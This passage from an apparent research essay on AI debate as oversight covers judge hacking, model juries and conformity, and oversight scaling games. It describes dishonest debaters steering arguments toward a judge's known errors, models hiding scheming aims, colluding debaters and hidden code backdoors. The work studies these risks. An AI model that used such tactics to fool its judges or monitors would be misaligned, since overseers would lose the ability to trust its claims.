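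A critic has little to add when the judge is already strong. When Wells and colleagues also tried the Qwen model itself as the judge, it was nearly perfect at the start, and the results with and without a critic were hard to tell apart. This matches Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic has to be better than the judge at checking.

The disagreement about trained critics is harder to resolve. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than using none. The results may differ because the solvers were under different amounts of optimization pressure. A solver that picks the best of 10 or 20 samples can't stray far from its usual behaviour, so a fixed critic is good enough. Over a long training run, the solver can learn what a fixed critic misses. Gould and colleagues say that the benefit of a stronger critic may appear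 only under greater pressure, and 28 questions were too few to detect a small benefit.

### Errors that a debater can look for

A judge's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how well she will do against an opponent who looks for her mistakes. Voudouris, Witte and Akata make this case in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, they argue that a judge must be reliable in the worst case, across all the claims a dishonest debater could steer the debate to.

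In an invented example, a judge is right about 99% of short claims and consistently wrong about the other 1%. A dishonest debater can choose how to break up a false conclusion, and so which false claim the judge finally sees. If the judge's errors are scattered at random and the debater knows which claims she gets wrong, the chance that at least one of k available versions will fool her is 1 − 0.99^k, or about 10% for 10 versions, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

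A dishonest critic has the same opportunity against a true conclusion. If an honest argument rests on 100 short claims, there is a 63% chance that the judge would wrongly reject at least one of them, and the critic only has to challenge one such claim. Unlike with obfuscated arguments, the honest debater may know exactly what is wrong with the challenge and say so, but the judge still sides with the critic.

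One reply is to design the debate to tolerate some errors. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats a debate as a shortcut for a much larger procedure in which people answer many small questions. Designers can change that procedure, for instance by adding counterarguments or training the judges differently, and include an allowance, ε, for human error. He presents this as a partial remedy.

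The simplest version might be to put each final claim to the judge in three wordings and take the majority answer. If her errors on the three wordings were independent, she would misjudge about 0.03% of claims instead of 1%, and a debater with 100 versions would succeed only 3% of the time. But a judge who trusts precise figures will probably trust them in all three wordings. If half of her errors persist in all three, the debater still succeeds about 39% of the time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues more generally that debate has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

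In reply to Irving, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Testing people on ordinary questions wouldn't be enough, because a trained debater will look for questions that people do unusually badly on.

A different reply is to accept some errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) says that to argue a system trained by debate is safe, a developer would have to show, among other things, that doing well at debate implies being mostly honest and that the system's work can tolerate some mistakes. Tolerating mistakes is reasonable for a research assistant whose occasional errors somebody will catch later. But a system that wins by judge hacking can do well at debate without being mostly honest, so the UK AI Security Institute's summary lists "good human input" among the conditions that debate needs.

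Word limits are a reply of a more practical kind, and they worked in the Gemini experiment. Wells and colleagues suggest others, such as penalising critics for spurious objections and having both sides make their final statements simultaneously, but they don't know whether such repairs would add up to a robust method or just expose subtler failures. (Voudouris and colleagues also propose changes on the judge's side, including juries.)

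How much the worst case matters in practice depends on whether training finds it. Unlike the invented debater, which knew all of the judge's errors, a real debater learns only from the attempts it makes. Training exposed a serious weakness in the Llama judge after about 50 steps, but the Gemini judge, which faced critics with a strict word limit, held up much longer. Stronger debaters would presumably be better at finding a judge's errors, so they may exploit a judge that earlier debaters did not.

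## Panels of judges and discussion among models

Voudouris and colleagues suggested juries because a debater who has found one judge's weak spot may not fool three judges with different weak spots. The judges could vote separately or discuss the debate before deciding, and research on human crowds offers reasons for both.

### The case for voting and the case for talking

The argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose judges choose between two answers, each judge is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of judges grows. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three judges is right 65% of the time, and among seven, 71%. Voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong.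 If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right only 35% of the time.

Discussion puts the judges' independence at risk. If two judges copy the third, their three votes carry no more information than one. But discussion can also improve each judge's answer. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested both effects on 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French towns. In groups averaging almost 60 people, participants thought about a problem alone for five minutes and then talked to their neighbours. On logical and mathematical problems, including a version of the bat and ball, discussion improved both the individual answers and the majority's answer. On factual questions, such as how many goals teams scored at the 2010 World Cup, it improved individual estimates and either improved the crowd's combined estimate or left it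 unchanged.

Mercier and Claidière also describe a larger experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018), in which 5,180 people estimated quantities and then talked for one minute in groups of five. Again, both the individual and the combined estimates improved.

So discussion need not destroy the benefit of a crowd. People in a crowd can bring different knowledge. One may remember how many matches the World Cup had, and another what a typical score was. But judges who have all read the same debate on an unfamiliar subject may have much less to tell one another.

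### Human judges after a debate

Carro and colleagues compared voting with discussion in an experiment with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor, set an energy record or never achieved fusion. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

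| Who decided | Before | After debate or consultancy | p-value for that change | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 | |
| Single judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 | |
| Three judges, simple vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 | |
| Three judges, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 | |
| Judges who then talked to other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 | 62.2% |
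| Judges who then talked to two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 | 57.1% |

Debate made judges more accurate and consultancy didn't, although consultancy raised their confidence more (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate). The 16-point gain for single judges is probably too high, because that group started unusually low by chance. The people in the last two rows also judged the debate alone before talking to anyone. Across all 324 people, accuracy when judging alone rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about 10 points. Another group answered a question about a related claim after the debate and was right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

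The evidence for voting is weaker than it looks in the table. Carro and colleagues assembled the 72 voting groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate. Their tests compare each group's vote before and after the debate, so they show that debate helps groups but not that groups beat single judges. With samples this small, chance could easily produce the gap between 57.6% and 65.3%. Weighted voting beat simple voting by only two groups out of 72.

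Still, the result is about what Condorcet's argument predicts. If three independent judges are each right 58.6% of the time, their majority should be right 62.8% of the time, and the simple vote was right 62.5% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence is also reasonable here, because more confident judges were right more often. Those who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. But if a debater had learned to make judges confident in false answers, this weighting could make the panel less accurate.

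Discussion after the debate did not make judges more accurate. The 127 people who talked to other people did so by text chat, in groups of two to four, for three to ten minutes. Six of them switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the Swiss students' discussions of the puzzle about Linda, by contrast, correct members almost always won, and they could work through both cases for someone who disagreed. After the debate, the judges' task was closer to a vocabulary question than to a proof. A judge who correctly believed that the reactor had set a record could only repeat what a debater wrote, because nobody in the group knew more and the rules forbade looking anything up.

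### Model judges and their panels

Results were mixed when Carro and colleagues used language models as judges. The models often had the relevant facts already, and the five from large companies were right between 85% and 93% of the time before the debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, but this could be chance (p = 0.068), and the other three didn't change significantly. All three small open models did worse after the debate, though only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72% to 48%, was statistically significant.

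The order of the arguments caused many of the small models' errors. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. Adding more judges like this wouldn't help unless half of them read the arguments in the opposite order.

The researchers gave each model on a panel a true or false general belief about the topic to control which side had the majority. Panels of three split two to one, and panels of seven split four to three. Uniform panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. For diverse panels, the researchers mixed five models and gave the judges different demographic descriptions.

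After the debate, the majority vote of three copies mostly matched the belief that the researchers had given to most of them. The vote was right 95% of the time when that belief was true and 12% of the time when it was false. Average accuracy was 54%, not significantly better than the 51% before the debate.

Uniform panels of three stayed at about 50% accuracy after discussion. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% (p = 0.022). However, Carro and colleagues counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could explain most of the fall, since these made up 4% of all panels.

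Judges in the minority clearly felt the pull of the majority. In uniform panels of three, 25% of them changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Whether the pull was stronger on judges who were right is less certain:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
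|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct judges gave way more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was not significant for panels of three (p = 0.55, or 0.22 after allowing for the judges' confidence). In diverse panels, incorrect judges gave way more often, and the difference was significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21). Carro and colleagues say the pattern in uniform panels could challenge the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that models may have held on to the false belief more firmly than to the true one.

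Diverse panels of seven became more accurate through discussion, rising from 58% to 64% (p = 0.006), while uniform panels of seven fell from 51% to 48% (p = 0.13). With three judges, the benefit of diversity was not significant. The experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of the demographic descriptions. The false beliefs also took hold least in the diverse panels, so some judges may have gone back to facts they knew from training, which wouldn't help on a question whose answer no judge knows.

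### More judges with the same mistakes

Increasing the panel from three to seven judges made no significant difference to final accuracy under any of Carro and colleagues' rules. Shared errors are a likely reason. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of seven 97%. If half of each judge's errors are instead shared by every judge, three judges reach 87% and seven reach 90%, which is the limit for a panel of any size.

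In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that the best panel of three judges was barely more accurate than the best single judge. They had 16 small language models mark solutions as correct or incorrect, and the best was right 89.55% of the time. They then formed every possible panel of three from the top five. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, a gain of 0.06 percentage points from using three judges instead of one, because the best judges mostly made the same mistakes.

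Laddha and colleagues also let judges criticise one another's verdicts and revise their own. Even the most successful discussions scored 0.7 to 3.3 points below their strongest member working alone. But these judges could see the reference answer, so they had little to learn from discussion. A debate judge doesn't have that answer, and a colleague might notice something she missed.

### Agreement that comes too easily

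Shao replayed 100 of the online groups that had worked on the four-card problem, replacing the people with AI agents. Each agent started from one participant's original answer. In the 45 groups where every person had posted a message, the people reached full agreement 51% of the time, compared with 85% for agents in chat mode and 96% for agents in reasoning mode, where the model works through a problem at length before replying.

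Agreement did not reliably indicate a correct answer. On the original puzzle, 84% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on the right cards, perhaps because the model had been trained on this famous problem. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle", but kept the logic the same. Almost all the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74% agreed on a wrong answer and 25% on the right one.

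To find out how much the conversation mattered, Shao hid the agents' messages from one another on the original puzzle. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%. Seeing the messages roughly doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, from 26% to 55%, but raised the share that agreed on a wrong one from 5% to 32%. Reasoning-mode agents agreed 91% of the time even without the messages, so most of their agreement came from copies of one model solving the puzzle the same way. Shao didn't repeat this test on the reworded puzzle. The 74% may therefore reflect a mistake the copies made separately, with little or no social pressure.

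Discussion appears to help much more in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). Teams of three or four models solved puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and a spy may do either. Anyone can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements. After the models discussed the characters one by one, their individual accuracy rose from 35% to 77% on puzzles with four characters and from 23% to 45% on puzzles with eight. Wu and colleagues didn't compare this with models that took the same extra steps alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps rather than the discussion.

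Majorities were hard to shift even here. Models that started in a correct majority ended up right over 97% of the time. Those that started in a wrong majority corrected themselves in only 3.6% to 34.4% of cases, with stronger models doing so more often. The figures for wrong majorities combine cases where a teammate had the right answer with cases where nobody did, so they don't measure how often a lone correct model persuades the others.

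### Giving in to peers

Experiments with scripted peers isolate the pressure to agree by removing most of the argument. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) asked models for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. After a model had answered correctly, three peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The model then switched to their answer in 8% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a single peer, models switched at most 10% of the time.

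Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity. In three of the four models, agents that had given in often still represented the country behind their original answer (Spain). This doesn't prove that they still believed it, but a panel's stated agreement may overstate how many members were convinced. When Qwen3.5-4B couldn't see its earlier answer, it gave in 89% of the time, up from 8%. A panel that does discuss should probably record each judge's first verdict and keep it in view.

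Models' conformity also depends on which group their peers belong to. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had 12 open models face seven peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels. Averaged over several kinds of label, the rate rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even arbitrary "Blue" and "Green" labels had an effect.

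In Solomon Asch's experiments on people, one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, however, a correct ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference, and conformity rose to 21.4% when the majority belonged to the model's group but the correct ally didn't. A correct judge from another company could therefore make a panel's error worse, although hiding the judges' identities might prevent this.

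Asking the models to reason before answering reduced their conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%. This is compatible with Shao's finding that agents in reasoning mode agreed more often, because a model that relies less on its peers can still make the same mistake.

### Overturning a majority vote

If majorities are sometimes wrong, a judge could read the discussion and decide when to overrule them. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies discussed 1,754 questions and then voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, or about a quarter.

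GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then read the full discussions and ruled on the split votes. It overturned 70 votes correctly and 94 wrongly, so the group would have done better without it. He and colleagues blame blind spots that GPT-4o shared with the models in the discussion. A simpler difficulty is that dissenters are wrong about three times as often as they are right, so a judge should overrule the majority only when the dissenter's case is strong enough to overcome those odds.

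A small statistical classifier did better. It used signs such as how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning, and it overturned 39 votes correctly and 9 wrongly, which raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. That gain is probably slightly overstated, because He and colleagues chose the classifier's threshold for each set of questions using the same results they reported. With a single threshold for all questions, the gain was 1.1 points.

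### What two-sided debate takes away

The judge of a two-sided debate has no majority to follow, but when three judges discuss two answers freely and disagree, there is always a majority because they must split two to one.

A majority can be real evidence. Suppose each of three judges is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. If two of them disagree with the third, the probability that the two are right is

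(0.6² × 0.4) / (0.6² × 0.4 + 0.4² × 0.6) = 60%

The third judge should then defer to the other two unless she has a good argument. But if the other two are copies of one model and always give the same answer, the probability that they are right is only 50%, and deferring to them counts one opinion twice. This may be why discussion did not help in Carro and colleagues' uniform panels, where the judges differed mainly in the belief the researchers had assigned them.

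The experiments on discussion don't directly test a debate between two AI systems. In the groups studied by Shao and by Wu and colleagues, the agents had to solve the problem themselves, and no neutral judge chose between two cases. The peers in the conformity experiments mostly asserted a wrong answer without arguing for it. No agent in these experiments had been trained against an opponent rewarded for exposing its errors. He and colleagues did use a judge, but it read a discussion in which one side had twice as many members as the other.

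Carro and colleagues' panels come closest to testing whether a jury resists judge hacking, because their judges read a real two-sided debate before they voted or talked. But the debaters weren't trained against those judges, so the experiment can't answer that question. If a panel is three copies of one model, a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the other two. Judges that are built on different models and vote separately seem more promising, but Carro and colleagues tested their diverse panels only in discussion.

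## Which oversight tasks favour the truthful debater

However a panel of judges votes, its members need something they can recognise as right, and the truthful debater has much more to show them on some tasks than on others. We can use Laughlin and Ellis's four conditions to make predictions about particular tasks, provided we also ask how well a false case can imitate the true one.

### Rating nine tasks

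The ratings assume that the debaters have trained to win and know more than the judge, and that the judge can use ordinary tools, such as a program that runs code or verifies quotations. Debate already gives the truthful side a motive to argue, so "debater can show it" means only that the truthful side can produce a demonstration short enough for the judge. In the column on imitation, a low rating favours the truthful side.

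| Task | Shared standard | Enough information | Judge can recognise it | Debater can show it | False case can imitate it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs, with a proof checker | High | High | High | Medium | Low | Inference |
| Short programs with tests | High | High | Medium | High | Medium | Debate experiments |
| Questions answerable from a source | High | High | High | High | Medium | Debate experiments |
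| Security claims about large code bases | Medium | High | Medium | Low | High | Inference |
| Contested empirical claims | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Debate experiments |
| Research proposals | Medium | Low | Low | Low | High | Inference |
| Long-range forecasts | High | Low | Low | Low | High | Inference |
| Value and policy choices | Low | Medium | Low | Low | High | Inference |
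| Claims about a model's own aims | Low | Low | Low | Low | High | Inference |

The debate experiments measured judges' accuracy, not each condition separately, so even the ratings in those rows are partly inferred. Averaging across a row would be a mistake, because a single failed condition can prevent a demonstration.

### Predictions and how they could fail

| Task | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
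|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs, with a proof checker | The truthful side nearly always wins disputes about whether a proof is valid | Debaters often get invalid proofs past a judge who runs the checker |
| Short programs with tests | The truthful side usually wins, most easily when the program is wrong and it can name a failing input | Judges who run the critic's inputs approve as many wrong programs as judges without a critic |
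| Questions answerable from a source | The truthful side wins, by more as both debaters improve | Training both debaters makes judges less accurate, although they can verify quotations |
| Security claims about large code bases | The truthful side wins if it can produce a working attack, and otherwise has little advantage | Judges reliably spot code with a planted flaw that neither debater can exploit |
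| Contested empirical claims | The truthful side has a modest advantage, which shrinks as debaters train against the judge | The advantage holds or grows during training |
| Research proposals | The truthful side has little advantage | Debate makes judges much better at picking the proposals that later succeed |
| Long-range forecasts | The truthful side has little advantage beyond what the checkable facts give it | Judges forecast clearly better after a debate than after reading the same facts without arguments |
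| Value and policy choices | Neither side has a truthful advantage on the overall choice, but one may on the factual parts | Judges with opposed values reach the same choice, whichever side has the more skilful debater |
| Claims about a model's own aims | The truthful side has no advantage unless a tool shows the judge something she can check | Judges identify deliberately planted aims from arguments alone, against a debater trained to hide them |

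Programs and security claims are lopsided. One input that makes a program fail proves that it is wrong, while a thousand inputs on which it works don't prove that it is right. The truthful debater's chances therefore depend on which answer happens to be true. A judge can take advantage of this by requiring anyone who alleges a security flaw to supply an attack that works when she runs it. Invented flaws then fail at once, but the absence of an attack is only as informative as the search for one. Suppose a program is as likely as not to have a flaw, and an honest critic finds 60% of flaws. If the critic finds nothing, the chance that the program has a flaw is still

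0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%

With a critic who finds 95% of flaws, it would be 5%. For a large code base, the judge probably won't know which kind of critic she has.

The evidence that debate favours the truthful side is strongest for questions that can be answered from a source. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right 88% of the time after debates about stories they hadn't read. Contested empirical claims are harder because there are many sources and they disagree. Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19 raised accuracy to only 70%. Both sides can quote genuine papers, so the judge has to decide which study was better designed, and experts may disagree about that too. A debater trained against one judge could also learn which kinds of study impress her.

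Evaluating research proposals depends on experience that is hard to put into an argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests that people may be able to learn some truths only by encountering many examples, and mentions research taste as a likely case. A researcher may rightly expect a project to fail because she has watched forty similar projects fail. She can tell the judge this, but her opponent can claim to have watched forty succeed.

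Long-range forecasts can have a clear standard of correctness. In 2045, for example, everybody will be able to agree on whether a country has more than 50 million inhabitants. Until then, debaters can demonstrate only the present population and the recent trend. Developers could train debaters on forecasts that resolve within weeks, but that training would never penalise a trick that persuades judges only about the distant future.

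Value and policy choices fail on the standard itself, as the dispute about the tram line did.

A model's claims about its own aims favour the truthful debater least. One example is whether the model is scheming, which means behaving well for now to pursue other goals later. Buhl and colleagues call this notion hard to conceptualise and formalise, so even the standard for judging it is unclear. Most of the evidence is inside the model, where the judge can't see it. If the debaters are copies of the model in question, they may also share an interest in hiding the answer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, mention that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and their simple form of debate does nothing to prevent it.

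### Results that fit poorly

Short programs rate well on the four conditions, yet debate gave no benefit to two of the three pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested on code. This is partly because the ratings predict who will win a debate, not how much the debate will add. A judge who is right 95% of the time without help can gain at most five percentage points. Debate should add most when the judge can recognise the answer but couldn't have found it. The logic puzzles in the same experiment come close to this case. The two judges could solve only 13% and 29% of them alone, and debate helped both. The code judges could solve between 52% and 65% of their problems alone.

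But the one code judge that benefited was the best solver of the three, so the judge's ability can't explain the difference. In both failures, the critic was no better at checking than the judge, which violates the assumption that the debaters know more. Such an explanation is easy to find after seeing the results. A fairer test would be the audit that Elasky and colleagues propose, which would test before deployment whether the critic is better at checking than the judge and whether the judge will verify what the critic says. If pairs of models pass this audit and debate still doesn't help them with code, the explanation is wrong.

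*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports small or no gains in mathematics and logic, where judges could already see the whole problem. A similar ceiling may explain some of these results.

The gains on unfamiliar facts contradict the ratings in the opposite direction. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' debates, such as the one about the fusion reactor, could not verify what either debater told them. The second condition was therefore not met and debate shouldn't have helped, but accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%.

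One possible reason is that true details tend to fit together and to fit what a judge half remembers, whereas a debater who denies that the reactor set a record has to invent a different history for it. The model had also been told to defend a false answer but hadn't been trained to do it well. The advantage was small. In the toy model, 58.6% accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 between the true and false cases, while the 88% from Khan and colleagues' experiment corresponds to about 1.7.

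When a condition fails, the truthful debater still seems to have a weak advantage. If that advantage remained after debaters had trained against the judge, the four conditions would be leaving out something important.

### The same task before a weaker judge

Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the supervisor falls further behind the system it supervises. They modelled oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to oversee, and a Houdini, which tries to escape oversight. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard looks for it. The other two games were Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer among them, and Wargames, a role-play about an AI system trying to escape from a company.

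"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" gives each model one Elo rating for general ability, from a website where people compare models' answers, and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. It predicts that a model's rating in a game will stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise steadily with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as possible.

On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling the judge. One would expect this when each debater faces an equally capable opponent. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, more capable models were hardly better judges.

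Engels and colleagues then used these trends to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. They chose the number of steps that gave the best result. For a gap of 400 Elo points between the first supervisor and the final system, meaning that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time, the estimates were:

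| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, and at this gap debate is estimated to improve on that by less than two percentage points. Debate's success rate is far higher than those of the other games, but random players almost never win those games, so the rates are not directly comparable. The rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

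The figures are extrapolated from fitted lines, and the models were instructed to deceive, not trained to. Still, stronger debaters fooled judges no more often, so the fall in debate's success must come from weaker judges, who could recognise fewer of the correct answers to the same questions.

The Backdoor Code results also bear on the prediction about security. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. This is mildly reassuring, though Engels and colleagues point out that the backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people.

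Demonstrability therefore depends on the task, the judge and the demonstrator. A proof in a formal language is perfectly demonstrable to a program that checks each step, much less so to a language model that reads it, and hardly at all to a layperson. Gould and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which may be why letting the solver reply to the critic hurt performance on formal proofs in their experiment. The demonstrator matters because an expert who knows an answer from long experience may be unable to show it to someone who could have followed a written proof. If a developer tests debate and then upgrades the debaters but not the judge, the earlier result may no longer hold.

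### Making a task more demonstrable

Since demonstrability isn't fixed, developers can often raise it by changing the task before the debate begins.

Tests let a judge check a program without understanding it, and they define in advance what counts as failure. But they miss bugs on inputs they don't cover. If a bug appears on one input in 10,000, 1,000 random tests will find it less than 10% of the time. A critic who knows which input to try needs only one test, so debate and testing work well together.

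Verified quotations give the judge facts that only the debaters had. The same method could work for records other than stories, such as an experiment log, as long as neither debater could have altered the log.

Smaller claims are easier to recognise as true or false, but Buhl and colleagues warn that when an argument is split, a debater may define the same term differently in different subclaims. Suppose the conclusion is that a program is safe to install. One subclaim establishes that the program is "safe" because it never crashes, and another assumes that it is "safe" with passwords. A judge who sees only one of the subclaims will find nothing wrong. The debaters could agree on definitions at the start, or the judge could allow cross-examination about what each word meant.

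Experiments can supply a fact that neither side has yet, which makes them the natural remedy for research proposals. Each debater predicts the result of a small pilot study before somebody runs it. Suppose the pilot succeeds 80% of the time if the proposed method works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A judge who started at even odds should be 89% confident in the method after a success and 18% after a failure. But if the pilot would succeed 80% of the time either way, a success shouldn't change her confidence, and a dishonest debater will want a pilot like that. The opponent should therefore have to agree to the design before anyone sees the result.

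Formal proof favours the truthful debater most, because a computer checks every step and the judge doesn't have to follow the argument. Until recently, such proofs were practical only for fairly small problems.

### A proof of 15,000 pages

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one rotation after another always gives one of the 24, and each can be undone. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. Under the classification of finite simple groups, each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

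The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The result has 43.1 million lines, nearly 3,000 for each page of the original. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work drew on 715 papers and books, and that Lean's kernel, which accepts or rejects proofs, checked every logical step.

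The project exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing assumptions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that the project had to resolve. If each of these was on a single page, a judge who read 100 of the 15,000 pages at random would have had about a 20% chance of finding at least one.

The most serious error concerned the unbalanced group theorem, a technical result that the classification needs. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof.

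In a debate, a critic who found the counterexamples in 1990 could have shown that a necessary part of the proof was wrong, and a judge might reasonably have ruled against the classification even though it was true. The argument had also stood in the literature for 40 years, so acceptance by experts is weaker evidence of a demonstration than one might think, at least when the argument is this long.

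Before the AI agents, the four conditions held for the classification only in a very limited sense. Mathematicians shared a standard and the articles were available, but hardly anyone could check the whole argument. Formalisation left the task of recognising a correct proof to a program, which rhetoric cannot affect. It also required a demonstrator productive enough to write the 43 million lines.

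### Proofs about software

Similar methods can change the rating of some security claims. Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes (the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits), whereas a fuzz test shows only that a program did not crash on the inputs tried.

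OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that reads a common file format, so software that passed its tests could look secure when it wasn't.

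A debater who can produce such a proof no longer has to rely on the opponent failing to find a crash. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only crashes, memory errors and failed assertions at particular entry points, for programs running on a mathematical model of a processor and operating system. A program can send passwords to another server without any of these failures, so a dishonest debater could truthfully call it formally verified and let the judge wrongly conclude that it is safe.

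Stronger statements are possible when someone has written down what the program should do. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression tool, follows the published standard for its format. Most software has no such standard, so someone would first have to write a correct one.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't confirm that the formal statement means what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

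aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it will pass the checker.

That mistake is harmless because it makes the proof impossible, but a mistake that makes the proof too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two.

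The formal statement of the classification is much harder to read than Fermat's. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, in an AI-written library. According to the Xena post, its author had yet to meet anyone, in November 2026, who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The post describes the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

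The proof is good evidence that no faulty definition left a group off the list. If the largest sporadic group were missing, for example, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and the agents couldn't have proved it. The proof is weaker evidence that the list isn't too broad. At the extreme, a definition that admitted every finite simple group would make completeness trivial. That is unlikely here, because the agents followed the published proof, but only examining the definitions can rule out subtler versions of this error.

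A second set of definitions would help confirm Axiom's. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) separately constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves their basic properties. A Lean proof that these match the groups in Axiom's statement would corroborate Axiom's definitions, much as a second correct member corroborates the first when a team works on a vocabulary task. The other 11, including the largest, would still need checking.

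A person would then have to read 5,600 lines instead of 43.1 million, and two debaters could direct her to the doubtful ones. Debate seems well suited to this, since a faulty definition is often easy to recognise once somebody points to it.

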